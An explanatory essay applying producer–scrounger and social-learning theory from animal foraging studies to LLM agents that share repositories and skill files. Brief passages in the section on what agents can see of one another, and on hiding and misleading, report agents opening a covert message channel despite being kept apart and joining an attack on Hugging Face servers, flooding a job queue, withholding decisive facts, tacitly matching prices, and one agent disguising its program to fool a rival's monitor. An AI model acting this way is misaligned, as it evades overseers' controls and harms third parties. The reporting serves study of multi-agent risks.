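# Producer–scrounger dynamics among AI agents that share environments and information

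## What is the producer–scrounger problem, and why would AI agents face it?

In a flock of feeding birds, some search for food while others watch them and take a share of what they find. Behavioral ecologists call the searchers producers and the watchers scroungers. The producer–scrounger problem is to work out how many members of a group will do each. A scrounger gets plenty of food when most of the flock is searching, but none if every bird is watching the others.

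The head position of a nutmeg mannikin, a small Asian finch, indicates its foraging tactic. According to *Scrounging by foragers can resolve the paradox of enrichment*, a mannikin that hops with its head down tends to look for food and ignore other birds' finds, while one that hops with its head up is looking for finds to join.

*Stable producer–scrounger dynamics in wild birds* (Aplin and Morand-Ferron, 2017) measured the split between producing and scrounging among wild great tits in an English wood. The birds fed at puzzle-boxes stocked with mealworms. A tit that slid the door open could take a worm, and the door closed one second after it left. A different tit that landed within that second could take a worm without opening the door itself. Electronic leg tags identified every visitor. In the initial experiment, scrounging made up about a third of all rewarded visits. Nearly every regular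 visitor did some of both, but the birds fell into two clusters, one scrounging on about 27% of visits and the other on about 86%. Individuals largely kept their habits from one winter to the next. Larger subpopulations had a higher proportion of scroungers.

### From flocks to coding agents

An LLM agent is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, that uses tools over many steps to pursue a goal. A coding agent, for example, edits files, runs programs and tests the results. Suppose five coding agents, each working for a different customer, have to speed up the same slow software. All five can read a shared repository, which holds the project's files and a record of every change. One agent spends an hour trying a dozen approaches and saves the one that works. The other four can read that change in seconds. The agent that searched is a producer, and an agent that waits for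 the change and copies it is a scrounger. Each agent saves the most work by waiting, as long as another agent does the search.

Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques (2026) built an experiment around this tension in *From Solo to Social Learning*. Each agent works on its own tasks and is rewarded only for those, but it can copy a peer's skill file, a written procedure that an agent reads when it takes on a task. Searching, copying and doing the task all draw on the same budget of tokens, the small chunks of text that developers count to measure a model's computation. An agent that searches, or thinks too long about whom to copy, therefore has fewer tokens left for the work that earns its reward.

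The problem arises only when agents are rewarded separately. A company that runs a hundred agents on a single task can order some of them to search, and it loses nothing when one agent reuses another's result. Plans for larger groups often leave open whether agents will be rewarded separately. AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch system had one agent improving a piece of code along a single path. Fortune (2026) reported that he told followers the next step was many agents working in parallel, with the goal "to emulate a research community of them". Whether such a community has a producer–scrounger problem depends on whether its members are rewarded for the group's progress or each for its own.

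### The basic terms

Social information is what an individual learns by observing others or what they leave behind. Personal information is what it learns by interacting with the environment itself. *Follow the leader?*, a study of small parrots called orange-fronted conures, gives the usual reason for relying on social information, which is that it is easier to get. A finch that sees a neighbor pecking at one spot learns where seed is without scratching for it. If a coding agent sees in a repository's history that a peer added a software library and removed it an hour later, it learns that the library probably failed, without installing it.

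Social information can reach an observer as a cue or as a signal. A cue is information that an action gives away unintentionally. *The evolution of eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls* gives the example of a frog that hears the wingbeats of an approaching bat, which flaps to fly. An agent's public commit (a saved change to a repository) is a cue when the agent made it to fix a bug and a rival uses it to work out which approach the agent is pursuing. A signal is an act or message that a sender produces to influence a receiver, such as a bird's alarm call or an agent's request for help on a message board. *The Indexical Voice*, which deals with the voices of humans and other primates, describes cues as information "given off" and signals as information "given".

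Biologists often define signals more strictly. *Metabolic costs of bat echolocation in a non-foraging context* quotes John Maynard Smith and David Harper's definition, under which an act is a signal only if it evolved because of its effect on others and works because the receiver's response also evolved. Software agents have no such history, so we have to judge their acts by purpose, which is harder to establish. An agent that writes a commit message warning against an old version of a file may be keeping ordinary records, or it may have written the message for other agents to find.

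Eavesdropping means using a signal meant for someone else. Some animals flee when they hear another species' alarm call, and experiments have shown eavesdropping across species in about 70 vertebrates, according to *Eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls* (Magrath, Haff and colleagues, 2015). An AI agent eavesdrops when it finds an answer that one peer posted for another and uses it for its own task.

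Frequency dependence means that how well a tactic works depends on how many others use it. In Laland's (2004) summary of the models, scroungers do better than producers only while scroungers are rare. A finch that watches nine others search can join any of their finds, but if nine finches watch one searcher, they must share what that bird finds. Similarly, an AI agent that copies from nine agents running their own tests can pick the best of nine results, but if nine agents copy a single tester, they all get the same result, including any mistakes.

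An equilibrium is a mix of tactics at which no member gains by switching. If a flock's scroungers are eating more than its producers, a producer does better to watch others instead of searching. Each switch leaves fewer finds to share, and the switching stops when both tactics yield the same return, a result that Laland traces to a 1981 model by the biologists Barnard and Sibly. The equivalent for coding agents is the point at which testing approaches yields as much per token as waiting for someone else's commit. Real groups can have a stable mix without equal returns if their members differ in skill. Among the great tits, birds that favored producing tended to collect more rewarded visits, and slower learners were more likely to scrounge. A slow learner might well gain nothing by switching to producing.

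### Copying, withholding and taking

Free-riding means benefiting from others' effort without contributing a share. Scrounging is free-riding that depends on observing others. Discussions of AI agents can easily confuse scrounging, in which an agent copies another's discovery, with two other kinds of selfish behavior: withholding a contribution to a common pool and taking a shared resource.

An agent that copies a discovery leaves the discoverer's version intact. The great tits copied a skill as well as scrounging worms. Researchers trained two males from each subpopulation to open the puzzle-box, and within weeks between 68% and 83% of the resident birds had opened it at least once. A discoverer that is copied can still lose its lead over the others and the chance that they will share the work of searching.

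An agent can withhold information without spying on anyone, by keeping back its part of what a group depends on its members to contribute. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) found that some LLM agents withheld information even when they had nothing to lose by sharing it. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, describes something similar in group decisions for which each agent held a different piece of the evidence. Discussions converged on what every agent already knew, while agents either never volunteered the decisive facts or failed to press them. None of those agents had a discovery to protect from a rival, so silence alone is poor evidence that an agent is hiding something.

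Taking a shared resource uses up something that nobody had to discover. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity. With no way to coordinate, they set up background programs that requested a place 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117.

Economists sort such cases by asking whether one party's use leaves less for others (rivalry) and whether a holder can keep others out (excludability). Dionisio and Gordo (2006) point out in *The tragedy of the commons, the public goods dilemma* that evolutionary biologists share the terms "tragedy of the commons" and "public goods dilemma" with economists but define them by effects on individual and group fitness. By the economists' test, the places in the job queue were rival and open to all. The facts in the group decisions were non-rival, and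 the whole group had them once an agent had spoken. A discovery in a repository is also non-rival, but its finder can exclude others as long as they cannot see it.

Secrecy therefore protects against copying but doesn't relieve a flooded queue. A remedy for one problem can also worsen another. Requiring agents to publish everything they learn, for example, would end withholding but give scroungers more to copy.

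### What AI agents can see of one another

Public code repositories provide the most evidence of AI agents sharing environments. Romain Robbes and colleagues, cited in *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), studied more than 120,000 repositories and estimated that between 22% and 29% had adopted coding agents by February 2026. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, traced more than 320,000 commits a month to such agents. Different agents work in the same project less often. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) reports that 8.3% of 2,807 popular repositories received proposed changes from two or more of five leading coding agents between December 2024 and July 2025. That figure is old given how fast the use of coding agents is growing, and it leaves out cases where several copies of one product work side by side. Agents can also watch each other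 without sharing a project, since anyone can read a public repository.

It is often easier to see work than to tell who did it. Some coding agents can be identified by a registered bot account or a line in the commit message, but Khosravani and Mockus also describe "silent" agents that change code under a developer's name and leave little trace beyond a configuration file. A scrounger can use such work without knowing whether a person or an agent produced it.

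Skill files are even easier to copy, because their authors write them for reuse. A skill file is usually a text file called SKILL.md that opens with a name and a short description, which an agent loads at startup to decide whether the skill fits its task. The instructions follow. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?*, collected 138,133 distinct public skill files from 20,556 repositories. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills*, compared 137,470 skills and found near-copies or adaptations of two-thirds of them. In 95% of the matching pairs, the two files had different authors, and the registries that list skills keep no record of who copied whom. These figures show that copying is easy and mostly goes uncredited, but not that agents did it, since people also write, copy and publish skill files.

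Message boards let agents address each other directly, and agents have made one where the designers provided none. In July 2026, OpenAI was evaluating agents that it meant to keep apart, but they found that they could create folder names that other agents could read in a package cache (a shared store of software components). About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way (Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*), and about 700 took part in an attack on servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The channels that designers intended are therefore a poor guide to what agents can observe.

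Agents can also see one another's prices. Anthropic had three to eight agents compete as sellers with identical costs, each trying to maximize its own profit. Even after the researchers removed every direct channel between them, the sellers matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board. A seller posts its price for customers, so a rival that uses that price to set its own is eavesdropping.

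### Three predictions

The ecological theory is more than four decades old, and *Switching spatial scale reveals dominance-dependent social foraging tactics in a wild primate* calls the producer–scrounger game the prevailing framework for studying how animals forage in groups. Researchers have only recently applied the theory to LLM agents. Jha and colleagues published in September 2026 and describe their work as bringing this tradition to self-improving agents. Eichhorn and colleagues' experiments on when agents choose to communicate appeared on November 30, 2026. Most of the theory's implications for AI agents are still predictions.

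The most direct prediction is that agents will free-ride on peers whose work they can see. Where copying takes less effort than searching, some agents will copy, and the group will search less than it would if agents couldn't see each other's work. Jha and colleagues found some evidence for this in a controlled test, where language models discovered fewer options on their own once they could observe peers.

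If finders lose something when they are copied, the theory also predicts that some observed agents will hide their finds. They might stay silent, publish late or move to a private channel, but each of these is worthwhile only if the agent loses less by it than it would by being copied.

Some agents can be expected to go further and mislead, because a false cue or signal can steer an observer that acts on what it sees. Anthropic has seen such disguise among coding agents with conflicting orders. Three copies of one model each had to translate the same program into a different programming language, and each took the others for saboteurs. One agent, writing in Rust, planned to have its program report itself as "typescript" so that a rival's monitoring script would mistake it for the rival's own. However, the agent was protecting its work from removal, and none of Anthropic's experiments gave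 an agent a discovery to guard against copiers.

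## How many members of a group will search, and how many will copy?

In 1981 Barnard and Sibly described flocks of house sparrows in which some birds were "searchers" and others "copiers". According to Giraldeau, Hogan and Clinchy (1990), only the searchers put time and effort into finding food, and the copiers ate from what the searchers found. Barnard and Sibly named the two roles producer and scrounger, terms still used. They treated the choice between the roles as a game because each role's payoff depends on how common it is in the flock. Other biologists found a similar division in flocks of Harris' sparrows, dark-eyed juncos and feral pigeons.

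In the producer–scrounger game, a bird can search for food or watch for others' finds, but not both at once. In the alternative "information-sharing" view, every animal does both at once and joins in whenever another finds food. Phillips, Peacock and colleagues (2018), in *An asymmetric producer-scrounger game*, explain why the difference matters. If everyone keeps searching, joining only moves food around, and the group eats as much as it would without joining. If an animal has to stop searching to watch, each extra scrounger reduces the amount of food the group finds.

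### Deriving the equilibrium

The standard formula for the number of producers comes from a model that William Vickery and four colleagues published in 1991. In a group of G animals, n search and the other G − n scrounge. Each find contains F items of food. The finder eats the first a items, called the finder's share, before anyone else arrives. The finder and all the scroungers then split the remaining F − a items equally, so each of these 1 + G − n animals gets (F − a)/(1 + G − n).

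Now count what each animal eats in the time it takes every producer to make one find. A producer eats its finder's share and one portion of the remainder:

a + (F − a)/(1 + G − n)

A scrounger has no finder's share, but it gets a portion of all n finds:

n(F − a)/(1 + G − n)

At equilibrium the two amounts are equal. Multiplying both by 1 + G − n and collecting terms gives n = 1 + aG/F. Dividing by G then gives the proportion of producers:

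n/G = a/F + 1/G

The first term is the fraction of a find that scroungers can't get. The second amounts to one animal, since at least one has to search even if searching brings no head start. The rate at which producers find food doesn't affect how many animals search, because a faster rate raises both tactics' returns equally.

Suppose a flock has ten birds, each find contains 20 seeds, and the finder eats 4 of them before the others arrive. The formula gives the proportion of producers as 4/20 + 1/10 = 0.3, so the flock has three producers and seven scroungers. At each find, the finder and the seven scroungers split the remaining 16 seeds and get 2 each. When each producer has made one find, each has eaten 4 + 2 = 6 seeds, and each scrounger has also eaten 6, 2 from each of the three finds.

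If all ten birds had searched and kept what they found, each would have eaten 20 seeds. But the first bird to stop searching would eat 72, because it would split 16 seeds evenly with the finder at each of the other nine birds' finds. Other birds would then stop searching too.

With no finder's share (a = 0), the formula gives a single producer. The whole flock then eats only what that bird finds, and each bird gets 2 seeds.

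At equilibrium, each bird eats a + F/G seeds, so a larger finder's share helps the birds much more than a larger find does. If every find doubled to 40 seeds and the finder still ate only 4 before the others came, the number of birds searching would fall from three to two, and each bird's intake would rise only from 6 seeds to 8. If finds stayed at 20 seeds but the finder could eat 8 before the others came, five birds would search and each would eat 10. A finder can gain this head start by eating faster, or by hiding its find if hiding it takes little effort.

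The formula is slightly off for small groups because it ignores how one animal's switch changes the mix. If one of the seven scroungers started searching, it would share with only six scroungers and eat about 6.3 seeds instead of 6. An exact count therefore gives four producers in the flock of ten. The difference is one animal, so it matters less in a large group.

### What the model leaves out

The most important assumption is that an animal can't search and watch at once. Nutmeg mannikins appear to meet it, since they hold their heads differently for each tactic. The formula also requires that every scrounger notices each find, arrives in time for an equal portion and doesn't fight over it. All members have to be equally good at both tactics, and each has to care only about its own intake, which may not hold among relatives.

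The formula also doesn't account for the food running out. If the food is living prey, a group that searches less leaves more of it to breed. Vickery (2020), in *Producing and scrounging can have stabilizing effects at multiple levels of organization*, found in a model that scrounging can allow several kinds of consumer to coexist on a single prey. The drop from 20 seeds to 6 is therefore a short-run comparison and could look different after a few seasons.

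Animals may also care about more than their average intake. A bird that needs a minimum amount of food to survive the night, for example, might prefer a steady supply to a larger but less reliable one. Koops and Giraldeau (1996), who studied starlings, compare the standard model with a "risk-sensitive" one that allows for this. The density of food clumps affects the amount of scrounging in the risk-sensitive model but not in the standard one.

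*Consequences of multiple simultaneous opportunities to exploit others’ efforts on free riding* (Dubois and Richard‐Dionne, 2020) drops a different assumption, that the group exploits only one find at a time. When several finds are open at once, the scroungers spread out, so each producer shares with fewer of them and each scrounger misses some of the finds. If k finds are open on average, the proportion of producers becomes a/F + k/G. For the flock of ten, two open finds would raise the number of producers from three to four.

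The number of open finds, k, depends on how many animals are searching. Suppose each producer has the same chance f of having a find open at any moment, however many others are searching. Then k is f times the number of producers, and the proportion of producers is a/F divided by 1 − f, which does not depend on group size. In line with this, Dubois and Richard‐Dionne found that larger groups contain proportionally more scroungers only if producers interfere with each other, and proportionally fewer if searching together makes producers more efficient. A simulation in which animals kept or switched tactics according to their recent success gave the same pattern.

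The effect of group size is one of the predictions that researchers have tested most, but a group can fail that test and still be playing a producer–scrounger game.

### Tests of the equilibrium

*Experimental evidence that group foragers can converge on predicted producer–scrounger equilibria* (Mottley and Giraldeau, 2000) reports the most direct test, which used three captive flocks of spice finches (nutmeg mannikins). The researchers fed the birds from an apparatus that let each bird use only one tactic at a time, and measured how many seeds per second each tactic yielded at different mixes of producers and scroungers. The scroungers' feeding rate fell in a straight line as scroungers became more common, while the producers' rate fell only slightly or not at all. When the birds could switch freely between tactics, the flocks reached the predicted mix after five to eight days.

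The finches must have adjusted through experience, since a week is too short for natural selection. They could have done so without calculating anything. *A unified modelling approach for producer-scrounger games in complex ecological conditions* describes a simulation in which animals update their preference for each tactic according to what that tactic has recently yielded. This simple learning rule reproduced almost all the published predictions and experimental results on the game.

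Other experiments varied the finder's share. A finder can eat most of a small clump of food before others arrive, but only a little of a large one. Dubois and Richard‐Dionne cite several studies in which more animals searched when experimenters scattered the food in many small clumps instead of a few large ones. The results fit the standard formula. But scattering food also leaves more finds open at once, which encourages searching too in Dubois and Richard‐Dionne's model, so these experiments can't show how much of the change comes from the finder's share.

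The evidence linking group size to scrounging among the great tits comes from 176,107 rewarded visits over three winters, in subpopulations of 40 to 102 birds. Within a subpopulation, Aplin and Morand-Ferron found that scroungers tended to feed in larger flocks and to be more central in the social network. Nobody assigned the birds to groups, so scroungers may have sought out larger flocks as well as scrounging more because they were in them.

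Each puzzle-box also held about 500 mealworms, so a scrounger could take one without reducing the producer's meal, unlike in the formula. The results from the tits therefore support the general prediction about group size more than the exact proportion a/F + 1/G. After the first winter, the proportion of scrounging visits fell to 24% and then 23%, perhaps because more of the birds already knew how to open the boxes.

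### A test with people

In *An Agent-Based Approach to Study the Producer-Scrounger Game in Humans*, Avila-Chauvet, Segura and colleagues (2025) tested the formula's predictions on 80 university students in Mexico. Each student played a five-minute online game against three or seven simulated rivals, moving a figure around a field with four food patches. The student could dig in a patch, which uncovered prey one time in five, or go after prey that a rival had uncovered. A successful dig uncovered 5 or 15 prey, depending on the condition.

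The researchers scored each student's choices from −1 (all joining) to 1 (all searching), so an average score of 0.38 means that 69% of choices were searches. The researchers also recorded how many prey a student caught at a find before a rival arrived. Putting that number into the formula gives a predicted proportion of searching for each condition.

| Group size | Prey per find | Prey caught before a rival arrived | Searching predicted by the formula | Searching by students |
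|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 1.8 | 61% | 69% |
| 4 | 15 | 3.5 | 48% | 59% |
| 8 | 5 | 0.7 | 27% | 42% |
| 8 | 15 | 1.0 | 19% | 48% |

Students searched less in the larger groups, as the model predicts, and group size explained about a tenth of the variation in how much they searched. The model also predicts less searching when finds are richer, but the amount of prey had no reliable effect. In groups of eight, students searched slightly more when finds were richer.

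The students also searched more than the formula predicts in all four conditions. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, since most digs uncovered nothing and a student might dig several times for each find. The simulated rivals followed fixed rules and searched in about 70% to 85% of their choices, which should have made scrounging attractive. However, they also reacted without delay, so a student who tried to join a find may often have arrived too late. Avila-Chauvet and colleagues plan to slow the rivals down in future versions.

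Because the rivals couldn't learn from the student, the experiment tested how one person responds to a given mix of tactics. It couldn't show whether a group of people would settle at the equilibrium.

### When members of a group differ

The formula fails most clearly when some animals can take food from others by force. Phillips and colleagues watched young coho salmon hunt smaller salmon in a net pen in British Columbia. A salmon that steals prey from another's mouth takes all of it, leaving no finder's share to reward searching. A producer can protect its catch by swallowing it quickly.

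Their basic model tracks how much prey producers and scroungers have in their mouths. Prey leaves a mouth at rate γ, by being swallowed or escaping, and α measures how readily a scrounger steals. The two tactics have equal returns when the proportion of producers is γ/(αG), where G is group size. If that number is 1 or more, every fish should search. Larger groups should again contain proportionally more scroungers.

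In 24 one-hour trials with groups of 10, 15 or 20 coho, the researchers saw 367 captures and 109 attempted thefts. Only 19 of the thefts succeeded, so theft was a minor source of food. Small fish were 16% of the coho but made 43% of the captures, and they were the target of 64% of the attempted thefts. They kept 64% of what they caught and lost the rest to theft or escape. Large fish kept 95% and lost nothing to theft.

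Small fish attempted more thefts per head than large fish, contrary to the researchers' initial impression. Large fish succeeded more often when they tried, so the rate of successful thefts per fish was about the same for all sizes. It is unclear which fish gain most from stealing, because there were only 19 successful thefts and observers judged sizes by eye. Neither attempted nor successful thefts increased significantly with group size.

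Barta and Giraldeau's model in *The effect of dominance hierarchy on the use of alternative foraging tactics* predicts that when animals differ strongly in their ability to compete, dominant ones should mostly scrounge and subordinate ones should mostly search. Small differences should have little effect. How much an animal gains from its rank probably depends on whether it can defend the food.

Chacma baboons in Namibia fit this prediction. *Switching spatial scale reveals dominance-dependent social foraging tactics in a wild primate* followed 101 baboons for 801 hours and compared two sizes of feeding site. The larger sites were whole trees or clusters of shrubs, with a median area of 156 square meters, too big for one baboon to keep to itself. Baboons of every rank joined others there. At the smaller sites, which were spots within a baboon's reach, adults joined only those that ranked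 below them, so low-ranking adults had few chances to join. However, the observers could not tell whether a baboon had found out about the food by watching another, and some may have joined others at a tree they already knew.

Returns were unequal among zebra finches, as they were among the great tits. *Zebra finches in poor condition produce more and consume more food* reports an experiment by David and Giraldeau in which birds in poor condition searched more and ate more than the rest.

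### More food and lower intake

In the standard model, richer finds always leave each animal with more to eat, even though fewer animals search. *Enhanced Food Availability can Deteriorate Fitness through Excessive Scrounging* (Vacus and Korman, 2023) proved that this need not hold if scroungers can also find some food themselves.

In the model, animals pick fruit from trees. Producers and scroungers each pick γ units of low-hanging fruit, and each producer also picks 1 unit of high-hanging fruit. An animal eats a fraction s of what it picks and drops the rest, which it shares equally with the scroungers. The question is how each animal's intake changes as low-hanging fruit becomes more plentiful.

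In a group of three animals that each eat a quarter of their fruit before dropping the rest, all three search as long as γ is below 1/3. At γ = 1/3, each producer picks 4/3 units and eats all of it, because there are no scroungers to share with. If one animal scrounged instead, it would pick 1/3 of a unit itself and get half of the 1 unit that each of the two producers dropped, which also adds up to 4/3. With any more low fruit, an animal would eat more by scrounging.

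By the time γ reaches 1, no animal searches. Each animal picks and eats 1 unit of low fruit, and the high fruit stays on the tree. An animal that went back to searching would pick 2 units, eat half a unit at once and get a third of the 1.5 units it dropped, for a total of 1 unit, the same as it gets from low fruit.

Low fruit has become three times as plentiful, while each animal's intake has fallen by a quarter. Intake falls continuously over this range. At γ = 0.6, for example, each animal searches half the time and eats 1.1 units. Beyond γ = 1, intake rises again with the supply of low fruit, but it doesn't return to 1.33 until γ reaches 4/3, four times the value at which the decline began.

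This is because a producer's advantage stays the same while its losses grow. It picks 1 unit more than a scrounger no matter how much low fruit there is. But it drops more when it picks more low fruit, and scroungers share in everything it drops.

Vacus and Korman proved that, with three animals, intake falls over some range of γ whenever the finder eats less than half of its fruit before sharing. With two animals, intake drops suddenly at a single value of γ, and in simulations of four animals it declines over a wide range. Intake falls only if the animals have time to settle into a new equilibrium after the food supply changes. If they keep their old habits, they eat more when there is more fruit.

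The paradox can occur only if a producer's return depends on the number of scroungers. If finders ate none of the fruit they dropped, the number of animals sharing it would not affect them, and the paradox would disappear. Mottley and Giraldeau's finches are therefore unlikely to show the paradox, since their producers ate almost as fast with many scroungers around as with few. Vacus and Korman's result is mathematical, and they did not test it on animals.

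They found the same effect in a model of workers in a company. Producers put in more effort and make better products than scroungers do, and each worker's salary depends partly on its own product and partly on everyone else's. In simulations with four workers, raising everyone's ability sometimes lowered both the workers' payoffs and the company's total output. This happened when extra salary became less valuable the more a worker already had, or had no value above a fixed limit, but not when payoffs rose in proportion to salary.

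A coding agent faces a similar limit if it gets full reward for passing a set of tests and nothing more for doing better. If it could also use what other agents had found, a more capable version might search less, and in some cases a group of such agents might accomplish less in total.

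## What changes when the thing copied is information rather than food?

A discovery is non-rival, so its finder still has it after others copy it, whereas food is rival, because once one finch eats a seed, the rest of the flock can't.

The value of a discovery can still fall as more agents use it. If five coding agents use the same fix for slow software, sharing it doesn't reduce its value as long as their customers only want faster programs. But if the customers are competing for a contract that goes to the fastest program, the fix gives its finder an advantage only until the others copy it. Information can also be about a limited opportunity. Any number of traders can know that a share is underpriced, but their buying raises the price until no profit is left.

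Crowding limits scrounging in a flock, but it can't limit the copying of a fact that keeps its full value when shared. In the best-known model, information going out of date keeps the whole group from copying.

### Rogers' paradox

In *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (1988), the anthropologist Alan Rogers imagined a species in a world with two possible states. Each state suits one of two behaviors. An animal gains b if its behavior fits the current state and loses b if it doesn't. In each generation, a shock occurs with probability u, after which the two states are equally likely.

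Some of the animals are individual learners, which find the right behavior by testing the environment. Testing uses up a fraction c of the benefit, so they gain b(1 − c) more than an animal that guesses. The other animals copy a random member of the previous generation. Rogers allows for a penalty for copying, but this example sets it to zero.

A copier may copy another copier, who copied someone else in turn. If p is the proportion of copiers, the chance that the information comes from a test made exactly τ generations ago is p^(τ−1)(1 − p). The chance that no shock has occurred since then is (1 − u)^τ. After a shock, the old behavior is as likely to be wrong as right, so its expected value is zero. Adding up the possibilities for every τ gives the copier's payoff:

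b(1 − p)(1 − u)/(1 − p(1 − u))

Suppose the benefit is 1, learning reduces it by 0.2, and a shock occurs in 10% of generations. An individual learner's payoff is then 0.8 whatever the others do, while a copier's payoff depends on how many others copy.

| Share of copiers | Payoff to a learner | Payoff to a copier | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 33% | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
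| 56% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

Copying spreads as long as copiers get a higher average payoff than learners. The two payoffs are equal when the share of copiers is p = 1 − (1 − c)u/((1 − u)c), which is about 56% for c = 0.2 and u = 0.1. The group's average payoff is then 0.8, the same as if nobody copied. This is called Rogers' paradox because people generally assume that learning from others makes a group better off.

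The group would do best with about a third of its members copying, but even then it would earn only 2% more than with no copiers. A more stable world doesn't raise the average payoff either. If shocks came in only 1% of generations, copiers would make up 96% of the group, and the average payoff would still be 0.8. The average piece of copied information would be about 25 generations old, compared with about two in the original example. Easier learning does raise the average. If learning reduced a learner's payoff by only 0.1, learners would earn 0.9 and even the first copier would gain nothing by copying.

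*Rogers' Paradox Recast and Resolved* (Rendell, Fogarty and Laland, 2009) describes individual learners as information producers and copiers as information scroungers. Copiers do much less damage than the scroungers in the flock of ten birds, where intake fell from 20 seeds to 6. They take nothing from a learner, so an animal doing badly by copying can always go back to learning and earn 0.8, whereas a bird that goes back to searching still has to share what it finds.

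That protection can fail when individuals see only their neighbors. Rendell and colleagues simulated 6,400 individuals on a grid. When individuals copied only their neighbors and offspring settled next to their parents, copying could spread even though it pushed the average payoff below what a population of learners would earn. Under other conditions, copying raised the average above that level.

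### Checking what one copies

The copiers in Rogers' model never notice whether the behavior they copied works. In *Critical social learning*, Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007) studied individuals that copy first and learn for themselves only if the copied behavior works poorly. They found that this strategy always does better than pure copying and usually better than pure individual learning.

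Rogers' example shows how large the gain can be. Suppose everyone uses this strategy and can tell whether a behavior works without lowering their payoff. Everyone in the previous generation ended up with the right behavior, so a copy fails only if a shock has changed the state, which happens in 5% of generations. An individual's payoff is therefore 1 in 95% of cases and 0.8 in the rest. The average is 0.99, almost the full benefit, and each generation does far less testing than in Rogers' equilibrium.

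The result depends on how much checking reduces an individual's payoff. If a check reduces it by 0.19 or more, the group does no better than a group of individual learners. Problems can start with a smaller reduction, because an individual that copies without checking earns 0.9 as long as everyone else checks. Once a check reduces the payoff by more than 0.09, an individual does better by skipping it, and can free-ride on others' checking as well as on their learning. A coding agent that copies a fix can often check it easily by running the project's tests. A copied judgment, such as which of two designs will be easier to maintain a year later, is harder to check.

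Enquist and colleagues list three conditions under which their strategy can become unstable: copying is very inaccurate, the environment changes very often, or copying takes much more effort than learning alone. In some of their simulations, Rendell and colleagues found that pure copying beat both this strategy and its reverse, in which individuals try to learn alone first and copy only if they fail. Checking is only one way to copy selectively. *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies* reports that researchers have documented at least 26 strategies since the 1980s, including copying the majority and copying successful people.

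Copying can also raise the average payoff by giving individuals skills that they might fail to learn on their own. In a model from Boyd and Richerson (1996), in *Why Culture is Common, but Cultural Evolution is Rare*, an individual that tries to learn a skill alone succeeds with probability δ. A social learner watches n members of the previous generation, copies the skill if any of them has it, and otherwise tries to learn it alone. Social learners do better than individual learners at every mix of the two if

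(1 − (1 − δ)^n)(1 − γ)[D(1 − δ) + C_I − C_S] > K

Here γ is the chance that the world has changed and made the old skill useless. D is the value of the skill, C_I and C_S are the costs of learning it individually and socially, and K is the fixed cost of being able to learn by watching.

Suppose a skill is worth 1 and costs 0.2 to learn alone and nothing to copy, with a 10% chance of change and three individuals to watch. If everyone who tries to learn the skill alone succeeds, the left side is 0.18, which is the saved cost of learning multiplied by the chance that the skill is still useful. If half succeed, it rises to 0.55, because copying also provides a skill that the individual might have failed to learn alone. If only 5% succeed, it falls to 0.15, because a social learner seldom sees anyone with the skill. The ability to copy is therefore slow to become useful for the hardest skills,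 since someone must have the skill before anyone can copy it.

### The 2010 tournament

Rogers' model has only two kinds of learner. *Why Copy Others?* (Rendell, 2010) compares many more, using a computer tournament that drew 104 entries. Each entry was a set of rules for simulated agents in a world with 100 possible behaviors. Most behaviors had low payoffs and a few had high ones, and the payoffs changed at random over time.

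In each round an agent could "innovate" to learn a new behavior and its exact payoff, "observe" to see, with some error, what another agent was doing, or "exploit" a behavior it already knew. Agents earned payoffs only by exploiting. They died at random, and agents with higher average earnings were more likely to produce the replacements. An entry's score was its share of the population late in the simulation.

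Innovating and observing each took one round, whereas in Rogers' example copying takes less effort than innovating. The best entries still learned almost entirely by copying. The winner, *discountmachine*, gave less weight to older information, and discounted it more heavily when the world seemed to be changing fast. When the organizers altered it to learn only by innovating, it came last among the ten finalists. In direct contests with this altered version, the original dominated until the chance of payoffs changing each round reached 50%.

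Copying won even though 53% of the observations in the first stage taught the agent no new behavior, mostly because the agent already knew the behavior it saw. Agents usually performed the best behavior they knew, so observers saw a selection of good behaviors, while innovators learned random ones. The payoffs of random behaviors might, for example, follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1. The better of two behaviors would then have an average payoff of 1.5, and the best of five about 2.3. Copying did poorly in modified simulations that removed this selection of good behaviors.

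The entries that did best in competition tended to earn the least when they made up the whole population. Entries that mixed copying and innovating earned more on their own, but pure copiers could invade them and lower the average payoff. Rendell calls this a parasitic effect. Pure copiers could keep their own payoffs high only because copying errors sometimes produced a new behavior. Without such errors, they needed other entries to innovate.

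An observer benefits from this filtering only if what it sees reflects a good choice. *Don't Believe Everything You Hear; Preserving Relevant Information by Discarding Social Information* (Salge and Polani, 2014) simulates ten agents looking for treasure in ten locations. Agents could see where others searched but not whether they found anything. When an agent found the treasure, a new agent with no knowledge took its place. Agents searching alone found the treasure on 18% of their turns. With the treasure in a fixed place, a single copier among nine independent searchers found it on 30% of turns, and a group of only copiers found it on 99%.

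The treasure then had a 1% chance of moving each turn. Success in the all-copier group fell to 10%, no better than chance, because the agents all kept searching the same place. Each agent treated the others' choices as independent evidence, even though most of those choices were copied. Economists call this an information cascade. Agents did better when they randomly ignored some of what they saw.

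### Who makes the improvements?

An agent can also improve a method it has copied. *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution* (Miu, Rendell and colleagues, 2024) describes a later tournament that added a fourth option, "refine", which let an agent spend a round improving a behavior it already knew. Agents that copied the behavior also got the improvements.

Everyone earned more in a population with highly refined behaviors, but the agents that refined them generally lost out. They gave up a round of earnings for each improvement, and the improvements became smaller as the behavior got better. Refining benefited an agent only if it had the higher payoff for long enough before others copied the improvement. This head start is the informational version of the finder's share, and it is measured in time rather than seeds.

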